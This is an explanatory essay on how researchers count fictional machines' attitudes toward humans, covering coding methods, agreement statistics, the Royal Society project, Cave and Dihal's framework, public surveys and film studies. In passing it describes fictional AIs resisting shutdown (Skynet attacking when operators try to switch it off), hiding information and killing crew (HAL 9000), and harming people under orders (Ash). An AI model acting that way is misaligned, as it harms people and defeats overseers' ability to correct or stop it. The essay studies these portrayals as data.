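# How Fiction Portrays Artificial Minds' Attitudes Toward Humans: What the Counts Show and What They Imply for Language Models

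## What it means to count attitudes in fiction

The many thinking machines in novels, films, comics and games regard people in very different ways. Some serve or protect people, others use them, and a good number set out to kill them. Researchers who study the subject ask how the machine in a given story regards people and how often each attitude appears across many stories. They count any robot, android, computer or program as a machine character if it perceives, decides and acts within a story, whether or not it has a body.

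Stories have long varied in how they portray artificial beings' attitudes toward humans. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of workshops the Society co-organised in 2017 and 2018, begins the history with Greek legend. In the *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants who serve him faithfully. He is also said to have made Talos, a bronze automaton that patrolled Crete and threw stones at pirates and invaders. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their masters and destroy them. Examples alone can't show whether loyal or hostile machines are more common, so researchers use content analysis.

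A content analysis sorts a defined set of works or characters into categories by written rules and counts the results. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, adopt a textbook definition that begins with "the systematic and replicable examination of symbols of communication". "Replicable" means that other people applying the same rules to the same works should get roughly the same counts. Macnamara, in *Content analysis*, reports that the Swedish state church used the method in 1743 to test whether ninety unsanctioned hymns were blasphemous. The examiners mostly counted words and phrases and found no significant difference from the sanctioned hymns.

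To count attitudes in fiction, researchers first choose the works and the unit to count, then write labelling rules, have several people apply them, check how far those people agree, and report the share of units given each label. A decision at any of these steps can change the final shares.

### Choosing the works

A study's sample consists of the works or characters it covers and the rule researchers used to choose them. Ideally, researchers draw the sample at random from a complete list. Lacy and colleagues stress that only then can they attach a margin of error to a percentage and apply it to everything on the list. Nobody has a complete list of stories with thinking machines in them, so most studies of fictional AI use award lists, popularity rankings, databases or expert nominations. A margin of error has no meaning for samples chosen this way.

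Keyword searches return irrelevant texts and miss relevant ones. Lacy and colleagues cite a search of the *New York Times* for three African countries that returned 7,454 stories, 91% of which were mainly about something else. Researchers can correct for these errors if they measure them. Suppose a search returns 55 articles, 80% of them relevant, and a separate check shows that the search finds only half of the relevant articles in the database. The 44 relevant articles it found are then half of the true total, 88. In fiction, a search for "AI" also misses older stories, because writers imagined intelligent machines long before anybody called them AI.

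Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, addressed that difficulty by consulting people who knew the field. After discussions with fifteen members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers and critics, they chose seven to help them collect 115 fictional AIs, including 55 from Japanese works and 52 from American ones. They wanted a range of periods and media, and works that had a large social impact or some unusual feature. Where several AIs resembled one another, they kept only the original. That rule suits a study of how many kinds of machine writers have imagined, but it makes the sample a poor basis for estimating how common each kind is, because one murderous computer and a hundred imitations of it would count as a single case.

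### Choosing what to count

The unit of analysis is what researchers count, which may be a work, a franchise or a single character. The choice of unit can reverse the result.

| Work | Hostile machines | Friendly machines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

Two of the three works (67%) contain a hostile machine, but only two of the eight characters (25%) are hostile. The first figure is the chance that a story picked at random includes a hostile machine, and the second is the chance that a machine picked at random is hostile. The percentages of works can also add up to more than 100%. Work A contains both a hostile machine and a friendly one, so it counts toward both the 67% of works with a hostile machine and the 67% with a friendly machine.

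Osawa and colleagues counted one AI per work, the one with the most unusual features. With one AI per work, the hostile share of the toy sample is either one in three or two in three, depending on which of the two machines in A the researcher finds more interesting. Averaging the hostile shares within each work (a half, all, none) instead gives 50%.

*Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) measured violence both by program and by major character in 1,674 American television programs from 1967 to 1979. Restricting the count to major characters matters for robots too, because a *Star Wars* film may show thousands of identical battle droids, which would far outnumber the other machines in a sample if each were counted. Counting by franchise creates the opposite problem, because one label has to cover machines that behave differently. In *The Terminator* (1984) an android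 hunts a woman through Los Angeles, and in the 1991 sequel an android of the same model protects her son.

### Four attitudes

The written categories and rules form the coding scheme, and the people who apply them are coders. A scheme for attitudes toward humans records what a machine character wants for people. Four basic answers cover most cases:

- Cruel: the machine wants people to suffer. AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), keeps the last five humans alive so that it can torture them.
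- Vengeful: the machine wants to harm people in return for a wrong. Dolores, an android in the television series *Westworld*, turns on the guests and owners of the park where people abused her and her kind.
- Indifferent: human welfare carries no weight with the machine, and people are tools, obstacles or targets. The android in the first *Terminator* film shoots women who merely share its target's name, without pleasure and without a grudge.
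- Benevolent: the machine wants people to do well. Astro Boy, the robot child of Osamu Tezuka's manga, protects them.

Many characters need more than one label. AM hates its makers for giving it a mind but no freedom to use it, so a careful coder would mark it as both cruel and vengeful. Other characters change during the plot, so the coding scheme has to specify whether to count their attitude at the beginning, their attitude at the end or the one they hold longest. Many studies skip these distinctions and label any machine "hostile" if it intends or does serious harm to people, whatever its motive. AM, Dolores and the Terminator are all hostile in this sense, though they want different things.

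Attitude is separate from a character's role in the plot. The Terminator is the villain of its film but is indifferent to people, while Dolores is a heroine but vengeful. According to the Royal Society write-up, viewers easily identify with the robots of *Westworld*, whom human actors play with human emotions. A machine may also kill because it is trying to follow orders. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 is ordered to hide the purpose of the voyage from a crew it must otherwise inform truthfully, and the conflict leads it to murder. Osawa and colleagues class HAL with the "buddy" machines that work alongside people, and note that some buddies go out of control when human orders put them in a dilemma. A scheme that records only whether a machine kills anyone would group HAL with AM despite their different attitudes toward humans.

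Attitude also differs from tone, which is whether a work presents AI as good or bad overall. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a single worldwide system provides for everyone, people come to worship it, and then it fails. The tone is bleak, but a coder would struggle to call the machine anything worse than indifferent. Tone is easier to record than attitude, and according to Macnamara most commercial systems for analysing media sort content into positive, negative and neutral. Even an accurate count of bleak stories can therefore give the wrong number of hostile machines.

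Macnamara adds that researchers should settle the categories before they start counting. If a team adds "vengeful" after labelling fifty stories, the vengeful machines in those fifty have already been counted as "cruel" or "hostile", so the totals aren't comparable. Researchers usually avoid this by reading a small part of the sample first, drafting the scheme from that reading and from earlier studies, and then keeping it fixed.

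### Labelling and agreement

Whether a robot kills someone is what Macnamara calls manifest content. It is on the surface of the text, and two readers will seldom disagree about it. Why the robot kills is often latent content, which readers have to infer, and their inferences vary. Macnamara gives the example of Chinese reporters who called a new Volkswagen a "pretty lemon". They meant it as praise, since Chinese readers associate citrus fruit with health and fertility, but a Western coder would probably have marked it as an insult.

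Attitudes are mostly latent, so checks on coders matter a good deal. Lacy and colleagues recommend at least two coders, preferably three, who work independently, including at least one who did not help write the scheme. This tests whether people who didn't invent the categories can apply the written rules consistently, as they would need to do to repeat the study. Where coders still disagree, Lacy and colleagues advise assigning the label at random, because the most persuasive coder tends to win a discussion.

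Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, since two people who guessed would agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort machines into hostile and not hostile, and each calls half of the machines hostile. If they were labelling at random, both would say "hostile" for a quarter of the machines (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "not hostile" for another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

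How high kappa should be is a matter of convention. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a widely used scale that labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers that too generous for medical research and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Lacy and colleagues cite a stricter standard from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff for a related measure, alpha, under which researchers should rely on values above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

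Kappa tends to be lower for rare categories, and cruelty may well be one. Imagine 100 machines of which each coder calls ten cruel, with only five in common. The coders agree on 90 of the 100, which looks better than the 80% above. But two people who each say "not cruel" nine times in ten will often agree by chance, so chance agreement is now 82% and kappa is only 0.44. The low figure seems fair here, because the coders agreed on only five of the fifteen machines that at least one of them called cruel. Some statisticians object that kappa is unfair to coders when a category is rare. McHugh notes that the formula treats coders as if they guessed, which trained coders seldom do, and she advises publishing the plain percentage alongside it. Krippendorff recommends including extra examples of the rare category in the agreement check, so that there are enough cases to test whether the coders agree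 on it.

Osawa and colleagues had two experts score features of each AI, including its friendliness to humans, on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They report a single kappa of 0.86, which is high by any of these standards, but Lacy and colleagues ask for a separate check on every variable. The single figure does not show how well the experts agreed on friendliness, which is much harder to judge than whether a machine looks human.

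After labeling the attitudes, researchers report the share of each. A share is useful only if readers also know what was counted, what sample it came from and how closely the labelers agreed. For example, "a quarter of machines are hostile" means little unless it is clear which machines were counted and how.

### Who wants the counts

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have recently become interested in these counts. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which includes stories about robots and computers. Later stages, called post-training, shape it into an assistant with a set manner and values. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has the details of a particular situation. Because a chatbot is itself an AI talking with a person, researchers would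 like to know what attitude toward humans its prior makes likely for an AI. Counts of fictional machines are at best indirect evidence of that.

Public opinion researchers have used such counts for much longer. Gerbner and colleagues counted violence on television to compare the world it showed with viewers' beliefs about the real one. A later chapter by the same group, in Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), describes the procedure. Researchers identify patterns that recur across programs and turn them into survey questions about real life that don't mention television. They then compare the answers of light and heavy viewers who are otherwise alike. For instance, Gerbner and colleagues found that older people who watched more television were more inclined to believe, wrongly, that the old are the most likely victims of crime.

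Stories about AI can be studied in the same way. Most people have little direct knowledge of the technology, and according to the Royal Society write-up, exaggerated hopes and fears may distort research funding and regulation. *Scary Robots* surveyed the British public on how far they subscribe to utopian and dystopian narratives about AI.

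## The Royal Society project and the four hopes and fears

The narratives in that survey grew out of the AI Narratives project, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at the University of Cambridge. The researchers identified recurring themes in stories about intelligent machines and argued that these stories influence public opinion of AI. They did not publish how often each theme appears, and only one of their eight main themes concerns a machine's attitude toward people.

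### The workshops

The project held four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary and film scholars, anthropologists, historians of science, journalists, politicians and people from industry. They discussed which stories about AI are most common, how earlier public debates about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change had gone, how stories affect the development of AI, and what science communicators and artists could do about it.

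The Royal Society published the conclusions in November 2018. It describes the document as a "write-up", not a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by fixed rules and account for everything they find. A workshop's conclusions depend more on who attends and what they happen to know. The write-up covers the English-speaking West, mainly Britain, and gives no figures for hostile or friendly machines. Its closest statement about frequency is that many stories about AI are dystopian, some are utopian and some are a mixture.

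The Royal Society was less careful in the press notice announcing the document, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). There it called the write-up a "review" and asked why Western stories "predominantly" show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or tool. The participants may have been right, but "predominantly" is a claim about frequency, and the write-up has no count to support it.

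The workshops found that fictional AI usually has a human body, and the write-up gives several reasons. People see themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Writers often give machines human jobs, such as servant or translator. Film and television also need bodies on screen. Exceptions include the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) and the Minds, the benevolent AIs that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. A count of robots alone would miss these, but it would also miss HAL 9000 and AM, so it is hard to say whether it would make fictional machines look more or less hostile.

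Participants also found that popular portrayals tend toward extremes, with AI either ending disease and work or enslaving humanity. This is partly because stories need conflict, which makes dystopias easier to write well than perfect worlds. Film studios add to the effect by preferring projects that resemble past successes. The director Lana Wachowski complained that "movies are green-lit based on past movies", and the Royal Society connects this with the long life of the *Terminator* series. If these explanations are right, hostile machines could be common in fiction even if few writers expected real machines to be hostile.

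The other main complaint in the write-up is that a narrow range of people write and star in the best-known stories. Participants said that women and people of colour have more trouble getting their work made and seen, and that this limits which stories exist. They suggested that the fear of domination by a superior intelligence may echo colonial history, in which one group justified ruling another by claiming to be more intelligent. Twenty-five academics interviewed about AI narratives in the summer of 2020 made a related complaint, that stories of threat and of miracle cures had crowded out stories about what ordinary people might want from AI in daily life. The interviewers did not examine the stories themselves, so these answers are evidence of what experts believe about AI stories.

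### Four hopes and four fears

Two of the Cambridge researchers on the project, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, developed the idea of extremes into a framework. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their themes into four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to a parallel fear:

- Immortality and inhumanity: AI could help people live much longer, but they might lose their identity in the process and become more machine than human.
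- Ease and obsolescence: AI could free people from work, but it might also make them redundant.
- Gratification and alienation: AI could satisfy people's desires, for instance as a perfect companion, but they might come to prefer it to one another.
- Dominance and uprising: AI could give people power over others, but it might turn against them.

Cave and Dihal's paper cites fiction including the ancient Greek epic *Argonautica*, in which Talos appears, Isaac Asimov's robot novels, the films *WALL·E* and *Her*, and the television series *Black Mirror*. It also cites non-fiction, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about living forever, the manifesto of the anti-technology terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, and a White House report on AI policy. According to *Scary Robots*, which Cave and Dihal wrote with Kate Coughlan of the BBC, the framework comes from English-language Western portrayals.

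In this account, whether a hope turns into a fear depends on control. People welcome a machine soldier while it obeys them and dread it once it stops. Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable because whatever would fulfil a hope also makes the matching fear possible. They had already argued this in a historical essay, *The automaton chronicles* (2018), where they wrote that people want machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs a mind of its own, so it may refuse to serve. Dihal makes the same point in a lecture.

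The argument works best for dominance and uprising, where the machine makes a choice. In the other pairs, the fear can come true while the machine does exactly what people ask. The service robots in *WALL·E* feed, carry and entertain the passengers of a spaceship, and the passengers grow helpless because the service is so good. Banks's Minds are a harder case for the theory, because humans in the Culture have let machines run most of their society and Banks presents the result as a good life.

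### Why a list of themes is not a distribution

The framework shows which themes occur in the 300 works, but not how often. Cave and Dihal would have arrived at the same four pairs whether 200 of the works dealt with uprising and 10 with immortality or the other way round, because a theme needs only a few clear examples to be included. There are as many hopes as fears because Cave and Dihal arranged them in pairs, so the equal number doesn't imply that half of all AI stories are hopeful.

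The same caution applies to Cave and Dihal's remark in the earlier essay that every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart. Their examples are C-3PO, the translator robot in *Star Wars*, and David, the android child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). One friendly robot can be the counterpart to any number of rebels, so the remark is compatible with almost any ratio of friendly robots to rebels. Cave and Dihal also call rebellion "the most potent of all our AI fears", which describes how strongly the story affects people, not how common it is.

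Counting machines' attitudes toward humans in the 300 works would first require removing the non-fiction, such as Kurzweil's predictions and the White House report, which contain no machine characters. It would also require a new coding scheme, because most of the eight themes describe what happens to people and leave out what the machine wants. A medical AI that makes its patients immortal could love them or care only about completing its task, and both stories would go under "immortality". Under "dominance", the machine is a weapon, and its attitude may not come up.

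"Uprising" is the exception, since a machine that turns against people is hostile by definition, but the category includes machines with very different motives. It covers the vengeful androids of *Westworld* and Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, which attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Under a scheme that classified attitudes, Skynet would probably count as indifferent. Benevolent machines have no category of their own. The perfect friend under "gratification" comes closest, though it might be a product that pleases its owner without caring about anyone.

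### What the British public thought of the eight themes

For *Scary Robots*, the researchers turned each hope and fear into a one-sentence statement and put all eight to an online panel that the market research firm GfK ran for the BBC. They received 1,078 responses and weighted them to match the UK population. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI saw the statements in random order, without the labels. For each statement, they said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" and 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

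| Theme | What AI might do, in short | Heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
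| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend, which the researchers had written as a hope, worried almost three times as many people as it excited. The researchers take this as support for pairing hopes with fears, arguing that people see the matching fear behind the hope. They also say that people had heard of the two halves of each pair about equally often, but this holds much better for ease and obsolescence (53% and 55%) than for dominance and uprising (30% and 44%). They acknowledge that the obsolescence statement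 was faulty because it mentioned relationships and socialising, which overlapped with alienation.

The uprising statement was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". It didn't mention machines wanting to hurt anyone, and a more powerful machine need not be hostile. Banks's Minds, for example, are far more powerful than the humans they look after. The 45% who were concerned may have pictured the Terminator, or they may have disliked the thought of depending on something stronger than themselves. The survey didn't distinguish between these reasons, so it gives no estimate of how many people expect hostile machines.

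The results also give little evidence of where the ideas came from. The researchers did not ask how much science fiction people watched or read, and "in the media or in conversation" covers a news report about factory robots as well as a film. Earlier in the survey, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety, with or without an explanation, some in a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, of whom six named Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers consider this too few to support any conclusion.

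Differences between groups offer weak clues about where the uprising idea comes from. Men were more likely than women to have heard of it (48% against 39%), and the researchers suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly aimed at adolescent boys. People with more education and income were also more likely to know the idea than people with less (47% against 39%). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator next to stories about AI. If people got the idea mainly from such images, the researchers would have expected a smaller gap or a reversed one.

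### Do stories change opinions?

The project's case for studying these stories depends on the claim that they affect what people think. The Royal Society's project web page, *AI narratives*, attributes the common picture of AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body to centuries of storytelling. This is plausible, because few people had met an intelligent machine when the Society wrote the page. But the case studies in the write-up are about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and concentrate on non-fiction. To test the claim for fiction, researchers need to know which stories people have seen and what those same people think of machines.

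In an early attempt, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. The respondents also completed the Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale, on which a higher score means a more negative attitude. In June 2010, 132 of them took part at a London "Secret Cinema" event, where the audience dresses up and explores sets before watching an undisclosed film. They answered the questions before entering a room with a robot Riek had brought, which copied visitors' facial expressions. The other 155 took the survey online later that year.

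People who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes toward robots. The correlation between films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in attitudes. Riek and colleagues also looked at each film separately. Seeing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL·E*, which they classed as positive portrayals, was associated with slightly better attitudes, though each film accounted for less than 2% of the variation. None of the films they classed as negative, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, had a significant effect in either direction.

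Riek and colleagues suggest that meeting robots on screen may work like meeting members of an unfamiliar social group, which often makes people like the group better. That would produce a correlation between watching robot films and liking robots, but the same correlation would appear if people who already liked robots chose to watch more of the films. The researchers note that a general interest in technology could also produce both the viewing and the attitude. They did not record how recently people had seen a film or whether they had finished it. The results also do not rule out that hostile robots put viewers off. Fans of the genre might have liked robots even more if they had never seen *The Terminator*, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether they would have.

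The study also shows that a film's label can depend on who assigns it. Riek and colleagues intended to use six positive and six negative films, though the paper names only five positive ones. They labeled *A.I.* negative, while Cave and Dihal use its android child, David, as an example of a benevolent machine. Both labels are defensible, because David loves his adoptive mother but the film is bleak. If Riek and colleagues had labeled films by the main character's attitude, *A.I.* would have been positive.

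Later surveys disagree on whether people who watch more science fiction view AI and robots more favorably. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a national sample to test whether news, science fiction viewing and conversations about technology predict opinions of AI. People who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more. In a survey about robotics, people who watched more science fiction had more reservations, the opposite of both Brewer's result and Riek's. A Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that the effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

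Experiments address the problem that people choose what they watch, because the researchers decide who sees what. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, compared people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role with people who watched a different film, and took measurements at two points. It argues that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. But a single film is a small part of what anyone has seen by adulthood, so this kind of experiment is better evidence about the effect of one film than about the effect of a lifetime of stories.

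For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected to happen. Students easily imagined bad futures, often drawing on films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!", and about a third of the group used a title as shorthand like this. Their good futures were brief, usually a sentence or two about better healthcare or safety, and few drew on fiction.

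Most of the students did not think the films would come true, but they expected milder versions of the same problems, such as people becoming dependent on machines or losing their purpose. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction gives people detailed material for imagining bad futures and very little for good ones. The interviews fit that conclusion, but the study had no comparison group of people who had grown up without such films. People may find disaster easier to describe than contentment whatever they have watched, just as writers do.

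Many of the students first thought of an image from *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so some probably knew these images from memes and conversation. A survey that counts every work once gives *The Terminator* the same weight as a forgotten short story, so it could measure the proportions of fiction correctly without showing which machines people remember.

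## Hand-coded counts of machines in film and television

Most researchers who have counted fictional machines by hand have used well-known films and television series, so their counts at least cover machines that people are likely to remember. Watching and labelling films takes time, and the samples are small, from eleven films to a few hundred characters. The researchers also counted different things. A computer scientist sorted films by whether the machine has a mind, an interface designer scored how positive each film is about AI, and a team of roboticists recorded whether robot servants stay loyal. In their results, friendly and hostile machines are about equally common, with one or the other slightly ahead depending on the sample and the labels.

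### Films with killing machines

In *AI and Cinema* (2002), Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, asked what ideas about AI most people pick up from films. He started from a list of 256 films with some element of AI, leaving out television episodes and short cartoons because there were too many. Because he was interested only in minds that work by artificial means, he set aside 36 films about cyborgs, which have human brains, and 20 about androids, which he defined as manufactured beings that think just as humans do. He had not yet classified another 117, which left 83 films.

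In 46 of the 83 films (55%), the machine has no self-awareness. Fisher calls these machines "mindless" and describes them as largely efficient killers. In the other 37, a central character is a machine with a mind, such as HAL 9000 in *2001* or David in *A.I.*, and Fisher thought the view of AI in these films was "not a healthy one". He did not count how many of the 37 have hostile machines, so 55% isn't the share of films with hostile machines. It leaves out murderous machines that have minds, such as HAL, and includes any mindless machine that harms nobody. Classifying the 117 unclassified films could also change the figure greatly in either direction.

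Giving each film a single label is also a problem when one film contains different kinds of machines. Fisher's *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema* (2013), the film list that accompanies the essay, uses a robot soldier from *Star Wars: The Phantom Menace* as its example of a mindless machine and C-3PO, from the same film, as its example of an active one. The robot soldiers are also hard to classify by attitude. They do serious harm, which would make them hostile, but a mindless machine has no wishes for people, good or bad, so "indifferent" is the nearest of the four labels.

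### Scoring the tone of a film

In 2018, the interface designer Chris Noessel scored films and television series from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive) for *Untold AI*, a series of posts on his blog, Sci-fi interfaces. The *Terminator* series starts at −2 because nothing balances its evil AI. *Transformers* gets 0 because its good robots balance its bad ones. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets +2 for the android Data. Noessel ignores Data's evil brother, Lore, to keep the measure simple.

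The average of all the scores up to 2017 is slightly below zero, but very different sets of films could produce an average near zero. Ten films that each feature a dull, harmless computer would average 0, and so would five films like *The Terminator* and five series like *The Next Generation*. Even a single title's 0 may mean one neutral machine or, as in *Transformers*, two armies at war. The average therefore can't be used to work out what share of the machines are hostile or what share of the films contain a hostile machine.

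Noessel also followed the scores over time. They begin very low with two German films, *Metropolis* (1927) and *Der Herr der Welt* (1934). In the 1950s, friendly robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, *Forbidden Planet* and *The Invisible Boy* raised the scores. Titles from 1960 to 1980 ranged from neutral to bad. From the 1980s, a period Noessel calls "It's Complicated", the scores drifted toward balanced. A trend line through the yearly averages rises over the whole ninety years.

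His second chart shows a running average, the mean of every title up to each year. It peaks in the 1960s, even though that decade's films were neutral to bad, because it still included the friendly robots of the 1950s. The average is also very sensitive at the start, when there are few titles. Two films at −2 followed by three at +2 would take it from −2 to +0.4. After a hundred films, the same three would raise it by about 0.06.

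At the right-hand end of that chart, the running average is slightly negative but the trend line is slightly positive, and Noessel could not explain why. If the software drew a straight line, the two probably differ because a straight line can't follow a series that climbs steeply and then levels off, so it ends up too high. In that case, a few films at the beginning could also account for much of the apparent rise.

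Noessel tested something similar by changing the starting date. He compared film buffs, who he assumed had seen everything since *Metropolis*, with a general public that knew only the last 35 years of releases. From 1973 the public's average was higher, because it no longer included *Metropolis*. In 2003 three sequels from two franchises, *The Matrix Reloaded*, *The Matrix Revolutions* and *Terminator 3*, lowered the public's average below the film buffs', so the public had now seen the darker set of films. The gap was never large, and it had nearly closed by 2017.

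Noessel was also puzzled when he split the scores by type of AI. Shows about AI of human or superhuman ability scored slightly below neutral. Shows with robots and shows with bodiless AI both scored slightly above it, although together they must be largely the same shows as the first group. This is possible if shows with both a robot and a bodiless AI, which count toward both averages, are friendlier than the rest. But Noessel reports robots in about 84% of shows, bodiless AI in 42%, and both in 16%, and groups of that size must overlap in at least 26% of shows. He doubted that his processing was at fault, but he could not explain the result and asked readers for help. The averages are so close to zero that a small error could change their signs.

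### Scoring characters

A Twitter discussion about the gender of fictional AIs led Noessel to label individual characters as well. For Sci-fi interfaces' *Gendered AI*, he rated each one on a five-step scale:

| Label | What Noessel looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | Virtue and altruistic motives | WALL·E |
| Somewhat good | Leans good, but is sometimes selfish or harmful, or gets its goodness from its master | JARVIS, Iron Man's computer assistant |
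| Neutral or mixed | Has principles but is hostile to outsiders, or is good and bad in about equal parts | Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* |
| Somewhat evil | Leans evil, but is sometimes kind, or gets its evil from its master | David, the android in *Prometheus* |
| Very evil | Highly selfish or destructive motives | Skynet |

He describes the result as a roughly even split between good, neutral and evil, with slightly more evil characters than good ones. About a third of the machines are therefore evil to some degree. Of the hand counts, this one comes closest to measuring the share of individual screen characters that are hostile.

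Noessel's rules for including and labelling characters affect that share. He explains in Sci-fi interfaces (2019) that the sample has 327 characters from films and television released between 1927 and 2018, and that a character counts as AI only if its mind runs on something other than living tissue. So the sample includes the robot wives in *The Stepford Wives* (1975) but not the wives in the 2004 remake, who have human brains in robot bodies.

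When a character changes during the story, Noessel labels its final state. A machine that hunts people for most of a film and repents in the last scene would count as good, and a helpful one that turns on its owners at the end would count as evil. People who remember a machine mainly for its earlier behavior might describe it differently.

He also decided that a character who has to obey someone else can be rated no worse than "somewhat evil". An obedient killing machine therefore gets the same label as a character who leans evil but is sometimes kind, however many people the machine kills. This doesn't affect the total when the two evil labels are added together, but it would matter a good deal for a count of extremely hostile machines, because robot soldiers usually follow orders.

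The scale mixes motives with effects, so its labels cannot be matched to the four attitudes. Skynet, which is probably indifferent to people, gets the same label that a torturer such as AM would. The middle label could cover a machine that takes no interest in people as well as one that loves its friends and attacks everyone else. Noessel calls the scale "wholly subjective" and considers it useful only for broad patterns.

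He found one such pattern by comparing genders. In a later post of *Gendered AI*, he reports that male AIs tend to be very good or very evil, while female AIs are closer to neutral and AIs without any gender are most often somewhat evil. The share of hostile machines in a sample can therefore depend on which kinds of machines the researcher includes, even if attitude plays no part in the choice.

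### Servants, friends and enemies

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues recorded something closer to how robots treat people. The team, roboticists at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, wanted to know what future users might expect of real robots. They chose 134 films rated above 5 on IMDb, an online film database, and labelled the 108 different robots they found. Servants and soldiers were the most common roles, together making up 47%. Another 15% were "freedmen", the team's term for servants who leave their duties during the story, such as Andrew in *Bicentennial Man*.

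Of the 59 robots that play a servant or assistant, 49 were loyal to their owners and ten were not. Cave and Dihal had argued that a perfect servant needs a mind of its own and may therefore refuse to serve. Most of the servants in these films never do, though rebellion may still be the story that frightens people most.

The figure applies to a little over half of the robots. Saffari and colleagues do not report how loyal the other 49 are, and these include soldiers such as the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin in *Terminator 2*. It is also unclear whether the 59 include the freedmen, of whom there are about sixteen. If they do, at least six freedmen must count as loyal even though they left their duties. If they do not, the 59 exclude the servants who were most likely to break with their owners. In either case, leaving service does not make the freedmen hostile, since Andrew leaves because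 he wants people to accept him as human.

A loyal robot can also be dangerous, depending on whom it serves. Saffari and colleagues' list includes Ash, the android in *Alien* (1979), which obeys the company that sent it and tries to kill a member of the crew. Ash could be counted as loyal even though its attitude toward humans would be counted as hostile. The team also labelled each robot's overall behaviour as good, evil, both, neutral or that of a tool, but could not decide about eight of the 108. The separate label for tools is sensible because a machine that only does what its user directs may have no attitude of its own to record.

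Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024), in *Robots in movies*, studied social robots, which interact with people, in 34 popular films and franchises. They found that the robots tend to be either exceptionally sociable or violent and destructive, so their relationships with humans are typically friendly or antagonistic. The sociable robots were slightly more common.

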